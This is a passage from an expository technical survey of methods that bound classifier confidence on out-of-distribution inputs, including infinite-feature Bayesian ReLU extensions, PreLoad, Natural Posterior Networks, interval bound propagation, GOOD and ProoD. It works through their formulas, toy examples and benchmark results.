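A Laplace approximation describes the weights near one trained solution, and the last-layer version treats the earlier layers as known exactly. But very different weights might fit the data just as well. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, studied this possibility in two-layer ReLU networks that predict a number. They restricted the first layer to 200,000 random candidates, which let them calculate the exact Bayesian prediction as a weighted mixture of Gaussians, one for each candidate.

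With ten inputs, up to 98% of the candidates contributed noticeably in some settings. With more inputs, a single candidate often dominated when the number of training examples was close to the width of the last layer. Even in these settings, Fisher and Marzouk constructed candidates that fit the training data equally well but made clearly different predictions, so an approximation around any one of them would understate the uncertainty.

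These results make it less surprising that last-layer Laplace can be overconfident, but they don't test the method far from the data, because the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs. They also give a reason not to expect too much from exact Bayesian inference. The spread of the constructed candidates' predictions did not shrink as the network and training set grew together, so a more faithful Bayesian network might be too uncertain about ordinary inputs.

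### Infinitely many extra features

The limit stays above one half because the logit's standard deviation grows only as fast as its mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds infinitely many ReLU features with random weights, which makes the standard deviation grow faster than the mean.

For a single input x, each added feature is zero up to some point c and then rises as x − c. The features start at regular intervals all the way to infinity, so the further out x lies, the more of them are active. Each contributes variance in proportion to (x − c)². In the limit of infinitely many features, the total for positive x is proportional to

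$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\, dc = \frac{x^3}{3}.$$

Mirror-image features do the same for negative x. With many inputs, the method averages the cubic terms over them. The random weights have mean zero, so the mean logits don't change. The added variance is close to zero near the origin, so the method can leave the trained network unchanged if centring and scaling have put the data there.

The mean still grows in proportion to t, but the standard deviation now grows as $t^{3/2}$. Their ratio falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so z tends to 0. Theorem 4 extends this to any number of classes K, showing that each class probability tends to 1/K for every input other than the origin. The proof uses the straight-line approximation in the weights and a multi-class version of the formula for z. Sampling gives the same result. At large t, the added random logits become much larger than the original ones, and because they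 have the same distribution for every class, each class has the largest logit equally often.

The convergence can be slow. The table continues the one-unit example, with a standard deviation of 1 for the last weight and an added variance of 0.1x³.

| x | Plain | Gaussian last weight | With the added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| 100 | 100% | 83.1% | 61.8% |
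| 10,000 | 100% | 83.1% | 51.3% |

Halving the remaining excess of confidence over 50% takes about four times the distance. A larger added variance would make confidence fall faster, but would also affect inputs closer to the data. When Kristiadi and colleagues scaled up test images, confidence approached the uniform value at fairly small scaling factors. Without the extension, it stayed far above 10% on MNIST.

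The basic construction does little for realistic outliers because it adds little variance near the data. An unfamiliar picture close to the average training image gets almost none. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also add the extra features to the network's hidden layers, where an outlier may lie further from the training data than it does in pixel space. They tune how much variance each layer adds, using either held-out images of the training type alone or those images plus blurred noise. The table gives the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, averaged over five outlier sets.

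| Training set | Plain | Last-layer Laplace | Extension, tuned without noise | Extension, tuned with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| SVHN | 17.8% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

The extension helps a great deal on digits but much less on photographs, and with CIFAR-100 the detector still accepts almost two thirds of the outliers. Tuning on noise slightly worsened calibration on ordinary images. Tuning on small ImageNet photographs, which are closer to the training data, improved detection further but made calibration worse. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that a single multiplier per layer can't give high variance to an outlier and low variance to a training image very close to it.

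### An extra class that outgrows the others

An older remedy adds a class for "none of these" and trains it on outliers. The logit of that class is an ordinary one, however, so far from the data any class can win. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, change the extra logit so that it must win. If G(x) is the list of features before the last layer, their method, PreLoad, uses

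$$z_{K+1}(x) = w_{K+1}^\top\, G(x)^2 + b_{K+1},$$

where the square applies to each feature separately and every weight in $w_{K+1}$ is positive. The other logits grow in proportion to the features, but this one grows with their squares.

Their Theorem 4 shows that the probability of an original class can't tend to 1 along a ray, whatever activations the network uses. A class can approach 100% only if its logit's lead over every other logit grows without limit. That would require the features to grow without limit too, and the extra logit would then overtake the class's logit. This guarantee is weak, because the probability could still tend to 99.99% if the features stay bounded.

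Theorem 6 is stronger and applies to ReLU networks. For almost every input, the extra class eventually becomes the most likely, and the proof shows that its probability tends to 1. The theorem assumes that no two features have the same row of weights in any linear region. This is demanding when the features are outputs of ReLU units, because any two units that are off have identical rows of zeros. However, the argument needs only one feature that keeps growing, so the conclusion is more robust than the stated condition suggests.

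The probability of every original class tends to zero, so the limit is not uniform. The ratios between these probabilities do not change, so dropping the extra class and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 restores the original overconfidence.

The theorem also doesn't give the distance at which the extra class takes over. Suppose training produced the extra logit 0.1x² − 5 in the one-unit example. At x = 10, the network would still be 99.3% confident in class A. The extra class overtakes A at about x = 13.7, and by x = 15 the probability of A is 7.6%. One could calculate how large a trained network's features must be before the extra class wins, but an unfamiliar photograph may well have features of ordinary size.

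Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 varied images and tested it on outliers that included noise multiplied by 10,000. These are the false positive rates at 95% for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Outliers | Plain | Outlier exposure | Ordinary extra class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 42.1% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Classrooms | 50.1% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
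| CIFAR-100 | 58.8% | 33.4% | 26.5% | 27.3% |

On scaled noise, PreLoad had a rate of 0.0% for all five training sets. The 20.0% for the ordinary extra class is an average over five runs with an equally large error bar, which is consistent with four perfect runs and one complete failure. Squaring the features thus removes a real risk. But on photographs, PreLoad and the ordinary extra class do equally well, so the benefit there comes from the training outliers and the extra class, not the part of the method that has a proof. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as outliers, PreLoad's rate was 80.5%, slightly worse than the plain network's 79.2%.

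PreLoad also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 71.9%. Adding the extra class to a finished network and training for a few more epochs kept accuracy at 76.8% but raised the average false positive rate over six outlier sets from 25.9% to 39.5%.

### Evidence that fades with distance

Natural Posterior Networks, Charpentier and colleagues' method of combining a feature density with a softmax output, also have a Bayesian interpretation, in which the uncertainty is about the class probabilities rather than the weights. The prior is equivalent to K imaginary observations, one of each class. The input adds n more, divided among the classes according to the softmax output. This number n, the scaled feature density, is called the evidence.

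With ten classes and a softmax output of 99% for one of them, confidence is 90.1% with 90 units of evidence, 54.5% with ten and 18.1% with one. As the evidence approaches zero, the probability of every class approaches exactly 10%.

The proof that n tends to 0 far from the data rests on two facts. Along almost every ray, a ReLU network's features eventually go to infinity in a straight line, and a density with bounded slope must vanish at infinity. If the density kept returning to some fixed height, the slope bound would keep it above half that height in a ball of fixed size around each such point, and infinitely many of these balls would contain infinite probability, which is impossible.

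Charpentier and colleagues rule out redundant features by assuming that in every linear region, no feature's weights are a linear combination of the others'. A feature that is constant throughout a region violates this assumption. As with PreLoad, a weaker assumption is enough, because a single feature that keeps changing makes the whole list of features grow without bound. The theorem fails only if all the features become constant, because the evidence then stops changing.

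The method's advantage is clearest on data without fixed limits. On a table of electric-motor measurements, Charpentier and colleagues left two classes out of training and used them as outliers. With the evidence as the score, the method's area under the precision-recall curve was 79.5%, compared with 32.6% for an ensemble of ordinary networks. Results on photographs were mixed. With celebrity portraits as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the method scored 76.9% and the ensemble 74.2%, but the ensemble scored higher with house numbers as outliers. Combining several Natural Posterior Networks raised the score on the portraits to 82.1%.

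A default prediction doesn't have to be uniform. *PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to predict how a cell's gene activity changes when an experimenter alters a gene that is missing from the training data. When the evidence is low, the prediction returns to the state of an untreated cell. The evidence level distinguishes this default from a confident forecast that altering the gene has no effect, which could look the same.

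Confidence fell as the number of unfamiliar genes in a pair rose from none to two. Discarding the 5% or 10% least confident predictions improved accuracy, whereas discarding the same share at random did not. But the score that Cheng and colleagues derive from the evidence and the predicted spread correlated only weakly with the measured quantity it is meant to approximate (rank correlations of 0.36, 0.12 and 0.25 on three datasets). Their training also directly rewards the score for ranking known gene changes correctly. Without that reward, the score was a much poorer guide to accuracy, so the useful confidence scores depend on this extra supervision as well as on the fading density.

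## How can confidence be bounded in a region around an outlier?

Suppose every pixel of a chimpanzee photograph may change by up to 0.01. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a useful limit on the classifier's confidence across all the resulting images. It replaces every number in the network's calculation with an interval that certainly contains it, then derives the limit from the final intervals. Asymptotic guarantees don't apply to such small changes, and CCU's certificates don't give a useful limit for them.

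Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used IBP to train classifiers whose labels provably stay correct within a ball around an input. Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), uses IBP to train a classifier to have a low certified upper limit on its confidence around each training outlier.

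### Passing intervals through the layers

A pixel with value x can take any value from x − ε to x + ε, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. The first layer multiplies these values by weights and adds them up. A positive weight contributes most when its input is at the upper limit, and a negative weight contributes most when its input is at the lower limit. Let $W_+$ be the layer's weight matrix with all negative entries set to zero, and $W_-$ the same matrix with all positive entries set to zero. If $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ are the lower and upper limits, layer l turns the limits of layer l − 1 into

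$$\overline{x}^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_+\,\overline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_-\,\underline{x}^{(l-1)} + b\big),$$

$$\underline{x}^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_+\,\underline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_-\,\overline{x}^{(l-1)} + b\big).$$

Applying ReLU to the limits is valid because its output never falls when its input rises. Meinke and colleagues give these formulas. A misprint in Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula for the lower limit puts the upper limits in both terms.

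Take a network with two inputs, two classes and two hidden units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$. The gap between its logits is $2h_1 + h_2 - 0.2$. For the outlier (0.2, 0.6) and ε = 0.1, IBP gives these limits:

| Quantity | At the outlier | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| $x_2$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
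| $h_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $h_2$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Logit gap | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The gap stays within 0.3 of zero, so confidence is at most $1/(1+e^{-0.3})$, or 57.4%, anywhere in the ball. At the outlier, it is 52.5%. The bound is exact here because the network reaches 57.4% at the corner (0.3, 0.7). The unit $h_1$ is off throughout the ball, so its interval is a single point and adds no width to the final interval.

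The calculation is much like an ordinary pass through the network, except that each unit has two numbers, the ends of an interval, instead of one. It takes little enough compute to repeat for every training outlier, and gradient descent can adjust the weights to make the intervals narrower.

### From intervals to a limit on confidence

With more than two classes, confidence depends on the gaps between all the logits. One could bound each logit separately and then subtract, but this would waste information. A feature that adds equally to the logits for dog and cat would widen both intervals, although it can't change the gap between them. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore subtract the two classes' weights before applying the intervals. If $W_k$ is the row of last-layer weights for class k, and $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$ are the limits of the last hidden layer, then class k can lead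 class l by at most

$$u_{kl} = (W_k - W_l)_+\,\overline{z} + (W_k - W_l)_-\,\underline{z} + b_k - b_l.$$

Putting these largest possible leads into the softmax function gives

$$\text{confidence} \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}},$$

where $u_{kk}$ is zero. If no class among ten can lead another by more than 1, the limit is 23.2%. If the leads can reach 5, it is already 94.3%. A useful certificate therefore needs narrow intervals at the last layer.

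### Why the intervals become too wide

IBP treats each number in a layer as if it could vary within its interval independently of the others. In the example, $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.6 and −0.2, and $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.6 and 1.0. If the next layer adds the two, IBP gives an interval from 0.0 to 0.8. But the sum is $2x_1$, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. To reach 0.8, $x_2$ would have to be 0.5 in one term and 0.7 in the other.

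This example contains no ReLU units. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, also point out that IBP's bounds are far from optimal even in purely linear networks. The cause is the wrapping effect. IBP encloses the values each layer can produce in a box, then computes the next layer's bounds from the whole box, including corners that no input can reach. Krukowski and colleagues reduce this effect with older forms of interval arithmetic that track how the numbers depend on each other.

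The excess width multiplies from layer to layer. If every layer computes the difference and the sum of its two inputs, IBP's intervals are twice as wide as the true ranges after two layers, four times as wide after four, and sixteen times as wide after eight.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analyse the effect in networks without ReLU units, which amount to a product of weight matrices. The two methods give the half-widths

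$$\text{exact: } \big|W_L \cdots W_1\big|\,\epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{IBP: } |W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\epsilon,$$

where the bars replace every entry of a matrix with its absolute value, and ε stands for a list with the radius for every input. In the exact formula, positive and negative terms can cancel before the signs disappear. In IBP, the signs disappear first. Mao and colleagues prove that with random starting weights, the ratio of exact width to IBP width shrinks polynomially as the layers get wider and exponentially as the network gets deeper.

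Training can reverse much of this. Gowal and colleagues found that IBP's bounds can be weak for networks in general but become tight if the network learns to keep them small. Mao and colleagues confirmed this in ReLU networks, where IBP training made the bounds nearly exact. IBP training also restricts the weights severely. In a two-layer linear network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, exact IBP bounds leave only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix free. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100. Mao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy from IBP training to this restriction.

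In practice, training with more precise bounds has produced worse classifiers than training with looser ones. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to harder optimisation problems.

### The GOOD loss

Let m be the largest of all the $u_{kl}$ for a training outlier. No class can lead another by more than m, so every term in the sum above is at least $e^{-m}$, and confidence is at most $e^m/K$. For ten classes and m = 1, this weaker limit is 27.2% instead of 23.2%, and for m = 3 it exceeds 100%. But both limits are lowest when all the logits are equal throughout the ball, so pushing m towards zero improves both. GOOD trains with m because the sharper formula causes numerical problems while the leads are still huge, but it computes certificates with the sharper formula.

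Even m can start out several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore dampen it:

$$L = \log\left(1 + \frac{m^2}{2}\right).$$

At m = 1,000 this loss is only 13.1. When m is large, halving m lowers the loss by about 1.4. When m is small, the loss is close to m²/2, so training can make finer adjustments. A reviewer of the paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues objected that only the gradient of a loss matters, not its size. The logarithm also reduces the gradient, which is 2m/(m² + 2), or 0.002 at m = 1,000 instead of 1.

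The full objective adds κ times the average of L over the outliers to the average cross-entropy on the training images. If the outlier term has its full weight from the start of training, it overwhelms the classification loss, and the network collapses to uniform predictions for every input and doesn't recover.

Bitterwolf and colleagues avoided this by gradually increasing both the radius ε and κ. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, they started with a network already trained with CEDA and trained it for another 900 epochs (passes through the training data). The radius increased linearly until epoch 204, and κ increased linearly until it reached 1 at epoch 298. For digits, with a radius of 0.3, they stopped at κ = 0.3 because larger values made training unstable.

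### Outliers that resemble the classes

The training outliers were 50 million pictures from Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but other pictures of CIFAR-10 classes remained. If one of them shows a dog, the network can guarantee low confidence around it only by lowering its confidence on dogs in general.

A quantile version of GOOD drops the worst-case requirement for such pictures. It sorts the outliers in each training batch by their loss L and applies the full loss only to a chosen share with the lowest values. For the rest it sets ε to zero, which penalises high confidence on the picture itself but not in the region around it. With a share of 60% and 128 outliers in a batch, 76 get the full loss and 52 get the weaker one. At 0% the method is a variant of outlier exposure.

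The ranking depends on the network's own confidence bounds, so nobody has to label the misleading pictures. But it also exempts real outliers that look like a known class, such as wolves for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, and a guarantee would be especially valuable for these.

### House numbers: strong guarantees on most outliers

The SVHN classifier trained with the full loss on all outliers was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training. The table shows its results for ε = 0.03.

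| Outliers | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| Classrooms | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Uniform noise | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Smooth noise | 96.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |

On the photographs, the adversarial and guaranteed values are close enough to nearly determine the true worst-case AUC. The certified limit on confidence averaged 16.7% on CIFAR-100 pictures, while mean confidence on house numbers was 91.5%. The exception is smooth noise, which is blurred random noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that it is hard to separate from house numbers because both are similarly smooth.

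Digit classifiers also had strong guarantees on some outliers, even at a radius of 0.3. With the full loss on all outliers, the guaranteed AUC was 99.4% for greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures and 78.0% for pictures of clothing. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.7%, so the error rate roughly doubled.

### CIFAR-10: a trade between ordinary and guaranteed detection

On CIFAR-10, the share of outliers given the full loss matters much more. These results use ε = 0.01 and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers.

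| Share with full loss | Accuracy | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 88.5% | 90.3% | 32.4% | 11.8% |
| 40% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| 60% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 42.6% | 34.9% |
| 80% | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| 95% | 90.4% | 80.3% | 52.0% | 50.8% |
| 100% | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

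As the share rises, the guaranteed AUC improves and the ordinary AUC falls, until at 100% it is well below the 84.3% of a plain network. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider 80% arguably the best compromise. There, the guaranteed AUC is 38.0% on house numbers, 55.2% on classrooms and 95.3% on uniform noise. The difference between adversarial and guaranteed AUC shrinks from 20.6 points at a share of 20% to 0.5 points at 100%, as one would expect if training tightens IBP's bounds.

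Raising the share hardly changes accuracy but lowers confidence. Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 test images was 95.1% for the plain network, 81.0% for GOOD at 0%, and 64.1% for GOOD at 80%. GOOD at 80% was right about 90% of the time, so its confidence was far too low.

The 22.7% limit for the chimpanzee comes from this 80% network, whose confidence was 12% on the original picture and 15% on a version altered to fool outlier exposure. That limit is unusually low. The network's certified limits averaged 64.4% on CIFAR-100 pictures, about the same as its mean confidence on pictures it was trained to recognise.

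ACET had an adversarial AUC of 74.5% on CIFAR-100, far above the 48.2% of the 80% network, but its guaranteed AUC was 0.0%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues applied IBP to the ACET network, the resulting limits on confidence averaged 100.0%. One of the paper's reviewers noted that this could mean either that ACET isn't robust or that IBP can't certify a network trained without IBP. The reviewer suggested repeating the calculation with ever smaller balls. IBP's limit approaches the network's actual confidence as the radius shrinks to zero, so the test would show at what size the certificates stop being informative. GOOD's worst-case detection is provably better than that of outlier exposure, since its guaranteed AUC of 42.3% exceeds outlier exposure's adversarial AUC of 11.0%. GOOD also has a guarantee that ACET lacks, but it is quite possibly less robust than ACET.

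Another reviewer argued that the balls should be much larger, because an outlier should remain an outlier even after visible changes. Some of GOOD's guarantees extend beyond the training radius. When Bitterwolf and colleagues doubled the radius for the SVHN classifier to 0.06, its guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-100 fell from 97.3% to 80.6%. For the 80% CIFAR-10 classifier, tripling the radius to 0.03 lowered the guaranteed AUC from 42.3% to 32.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 55.2% to 41.0% on classrooms.

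### Why certifying correct labels costs more accuracy

In most research on certified training, the goal is to guarantee that a classifier gives the correct label everywhere in a ball around each in-distribution image. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare GOOD with classifiers that Gowal and colleagues trained for this purpose.

| Training set | Certified property | Radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
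| SVHN | Correct label | 0.01 | 85.2% |
| SVHN | Low confidence on outliers | 0.03 | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Correct label | 2/255 (about 0.008) | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low confidence on outliers | 0.01 | 90.1% |

The networks and training procedures differ, so the guarantee may not explain the whole difference. But Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) write in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that certified classifiers still generally do far worse than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Methods based on IBP remain the best available, but Kaulen and colleagues tuned them all in the same way and found that recent progress had been smaller than earlier papers suggested.

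The difference probably arises because certifying a label imposes conflicting requirements on the same images. The network has to respond to small details that distinguish a cat from a dog, yet its intervals around every cat and dog must be narrow enough to rule out a change of label. GOOD doesn't constrain the network's output on the balls around in-distribution images, so the intervals there can be any width.

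The network doesn't need to tell classes apart around outliers, so it can narrow the intervals there by switching units off, like $h_1$ in the example. If the upper bound on a unit's input to the ReLU is negative, the unit outputs exactly zero throughout the ball and adds no width to the next layer's intervals. The digit classifiers seem to work this way, which would explain the flat output that made them so hard to attack.

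When outliers resemble the known classes, keeping confidence low around them again conflicts with keeping it high on ordinary images. This conflict doesn't show up in accuracy, because shrinking all the logit gaps leaves the predicted label unchanged. On CIFAR-10, it shows up instead as lower confidence on ordinary images and worse detection of unaltered outliers.

### Deeper networks and more classes

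The 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 equals that of a plain network with the same design, but the design is weak. The residual network Meinke and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 95.0%. GOOD's largest networks have only three fully connected layers and five convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image. In the conference's summary of the reviews, Bitterwolf and colleagues were asked to state clearly that they had been unable to train deeper models. Meinke and colleagues attribute this limit to IBP's loose bounds in deep networks.

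Having more classes adds to the difficulty. GOOD has to bound the lead of every class over every other, which takes 90 bounds for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. The loss depends on the largest bound, so a single loose one can keep it high. When Meinke and colleagues ran GOOD's code on CIFAR-100 with the settings for CIFAR-10, the resulting classifiers were less than 25% accurate.

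## Can the guarantee be moved into a separate detector?

GOOD uses one network both to classify images and to provide the guarantee, so IBP limits the whole classifier's depth and the number of classes it can handle. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) introduces ProoD, short for "provable out-of-distribution detector", which divides these jobs between two networks. ProoD trains a small detector to estimate the probability that an input is in-distribution, and applies IBP only to that detector. An ordinary classifier of any design chooses the label.

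### The mixture and its limit

Let p be the detector's estimate and $q_k$ the classifier's softmax probability for class k. ProoD's probability for the class is

$$p_k = p\,q_k + \frac{1-p}{K}.$$

This is CCU's formula with a trained network in place of the two densities. Since $q_k$ can't exceed 1,

$$\text{confidence} \;\le\; p + \frac{1-p}{K} = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,p.$$

The limit on confidence rises with p, so an upper limit on p throughout a ball also limits confidence throughout that ball. If IBP shows that p is at most 0.1 everywhere in the ball around a chimpanzee image, the classifier's confidence there is at most 19% with ten classes and at most 10.9% with a hundred. The derivation assumes only that the classifier's probabilities don't exceed 1, so IBP doesn't have to be run on the classifier.

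Subtracting 1/K from both sides of the mixture formula gives

$$p_k - \frac{1}{K} = p\left(q_k - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

The detector shrinks the gap between each class's probability and 1/K by the same factor, so the classes keep their order and ProoD is exactly as accurate as the classifier inside it. Confidence is high only if p and the classifier's own confidence are both high.

Meinke and colleagues call this redundancy the key idea of the method. They train the classifier much as outlier exposure does, so its output is close to uniform on most unaltered outliers, even those the detector misses. An attack can push the classifier's confidence close to 100%, but the certified limit on p keeps the final confidence down. But the redundancy protects against only one failure at a time. If the detector assigns p = 0.9 to an outlier, an attack on the classifier can raise the final confidence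 to 91%.

### Training the detector on worst cases

The detector computes a single number g, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. With N training images $x_i$ and M training outliers $z_j$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-g(x_i)}\right) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \log\left(1+e^{\overline{g}(z_j)}\right),$$

where $\overline{g}(z_j)$ is IBP's upper limit on g in the ball of radius 0.01 around the outlier. The first term rewards a high p on the training images themselves. The second rewards a low certified limit on p around each outlier.

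Robustness around ordinary images would reduce accuracy, and Meinke and colleagues also give a principled reason for requiring it only around outliers. A change too small to see can't turn an outlier into a member of a known class, so confidence should stay low throughout the ball around the outlier. A small change that resembles camera noise leaves an ordinary image ordinary, but other small changes make it so atypical that a detector should arguably reject it.

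The loss needs one bound per outlier, whereas GOOD has to bound every class's lead over every other. Training is also more stable. The radius and the weight of the outlier term still have to increase gradually, over the first 300 of 1,000 epochs on the CIFAR sets, but Meinke and colleagues found that 100 epochs in total would have been enough. The detector has only three convolutional and two fully connected layers. It takes up 11 MB, against 135 MB for GOOD's network, and adds less than a third to the memory the classifier needs.

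One constraint on the detector matters for the behaviour far from the data. Every weight in its last layer must be negative, which the training code ensures by writing each one as $-e^{a_j}$ and adjusting $a_j$. If $h_j(x)$ are the outputs of the last hidden layer and b is the constant added at the end (the bias), then

$$g(x) = b - \sum_j e^{a_j}\, h_j(x).$$

The $h_j$ come from ReLU units, so they are never negative. Each active unit therefore lowers p, and g can never exceed b. Starting training with b = 0 would cap p at 50%, even for ordinary images. Meinke and colleagues start with b = 3, which raises the cap to 95%, and report that the constraint did not harm accuracy or detection.

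The constraint also makes IBP's upper limit on g depend only on the lower limits of the $h_j$, so the detector can certify an outlier only if some of these units provably stay on throughout the ball. By contrast, GOOD can lower its upper limit by switching units off.

### Training the classifier around a frozen detector

Once the detector is finished, its weights stay fixed and the classifier trains on the mixed probabilities:

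$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(z_j).$$

This loss applies outlier exposure to ProoD's final output. Meinke and colleagues call the training semi-joint because the detector influences the classifier but not the other way round. Letting the loss change the detector would destroy the certificates, and the slow schedule that IBP needs is incompatible with ordinary classifier training.

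With the mixture, training acts mainly on the outliers that the detector has missed. Suppose a ten-class classifier is 100% confident about an outlier. If the detector gives the outlier a probability of p = 0.05 of being in-distribution, the final output is still nearly uniform, and the classifier's mistake raises the loss on that outlier by only 0.009 above the minimum. If p = 0.95, the same mistake raises it by 2.47.

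The paper's algorithm listings omit the logarithms and minus signs from this loss. Followed literally, the listing for separate training would teach the classifier to avoid the correct label. Its outlier term would have no effect, because the average of K probabilities that add up to 1 is always 1/K.

### The bias shift

The detector's loss gives ordinary images and worst-case outliers equal weight, as if half of all inputs were outliers. Meinke and colleagues consider this highly conservative. The equal weighting makes p low even on ordinary images, which gives good certificates but can harm detection of unaltered outliers. They therefore add a constant Δ, the bias shift, to b before training the classifier.

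The odds p/(1 − p) equal $e^g$, so the shift multiplies them by $e^\Delta$, which is about 20 when Δ = 3. A certified p of 0.05 has odds of 1 to 19, which become 1.06 to 1, so p rises to 0.51. For ten classes, the limit on confidence rises from 14.5% to 56%.

A perfect detector would satisfy

$$e^{g(x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{in})\; p(\text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})\; p(\text{out})},$$

where p(in) and p(out) are the shares of ordinary inputs and outliers. Changing these shares multiplies the right-hand side by a constant, which is what the shift does. Δ = 3 corresponds to 20 ordinary inputs for every outlier, or λ = 1/20 in CCU's formula.

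The next table shows the trade-off for three invented images and ten classes. For the ordinary image, p is 0.2 before the shift and the classifier's confidence is 90%. For the first outlier, p is 0.5 and the classifier's confidence is 50%. The second outlier has a certified p of at most 0.05.

| Shift | Ordinary image | First outlier, unaltered | Second outlier, certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
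| 0 | 26.0% | 30.0% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 48.1% | 56.2% |
| 6 | 89.2% | 49.9% | 96.0% |

Without a shift, the detector's mistake about the ordinary image gives it lower confidence than the first outlier. With a shift of 6, p is close to 1 for all three images, so the classifier alone determines the order of the unaltered images, and that order is correct. However, the certified limit for the second outlier is higher than the ordinary image's confidence. Both comparisons are correct only at the middle setting.

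The classifier needs this much influence because the detector is weak. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the detector alone has an AUC of 62.9%, compared with 91.1% for outlier exposure. The shift doesn't change the detector's AUC, since it leaves the detector's ranking of images unchanged.

To choose Δ, Meinke and colleagues trained seven classifiers with the same frozen detector, one for each whole-number value of Δ from 0 to 6, and tested them on the collection that had supplied the training outliers. Among the classifiers with a better AUC than outlier exposure, they kept the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If none beat outlier exposure, they kept the one with the best AUC. Δ can't be learned during training, because raising it is an easy way to increase confidence on the training images, and the result would be an outlier-exposure classifier without any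 guarantee.

This procedure selected a shift of 3 for CIFAR-10, 4 for Restricted ImageNet and 5 for CIFAR-100. A shift of 5 corresponds to 148 ordinary inputs per outlier. When the CIFAR-100 models used Tiny Images instead of OpenImages as training outliers, the procedure selected a shift of 1, which corresponds to fewer than three ordinary inputs per outlier. The shift was evidently a tuning parameter in these experiments, not an estimate of how common outliers are. Meinke and colleagues do suggest that an operator who knows the real proportion of outliers could use it.

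### Confidence far from the data

The negative weights give ProoD an asymptotic guarantee in addition to the ball guarantee. Along a ray βx, the detector eventually stays in one linear region, where its last hidden layer outputs βUx + d for a fixed matrix U and vector d. If Ux is not zero, every class probability tends to 1/K as β grows (Theorem 1).

No entry of Ux can be negative, because the corresponding unit would eventually output a negative number, which a ReLU unit can't do. (A leaky ReLU can, so the theorem excludes it from this one layer.) If Ux is not zero, at least one entry must therefore be positive. Let w be the list of last-layer weights. They are all negative, so $\langle w, Ux \rangle$ is negative too, and

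$$g(\beta x) = \beta\,\langle w, Ux \rangle + \langle w, d \rangle + b$$

falls without limit. Then p tends to 0 and the limit on confidence tends to 1/K. Since the K probabilities add up to 1 and none can exceed that limit, they all tend to 1/K.

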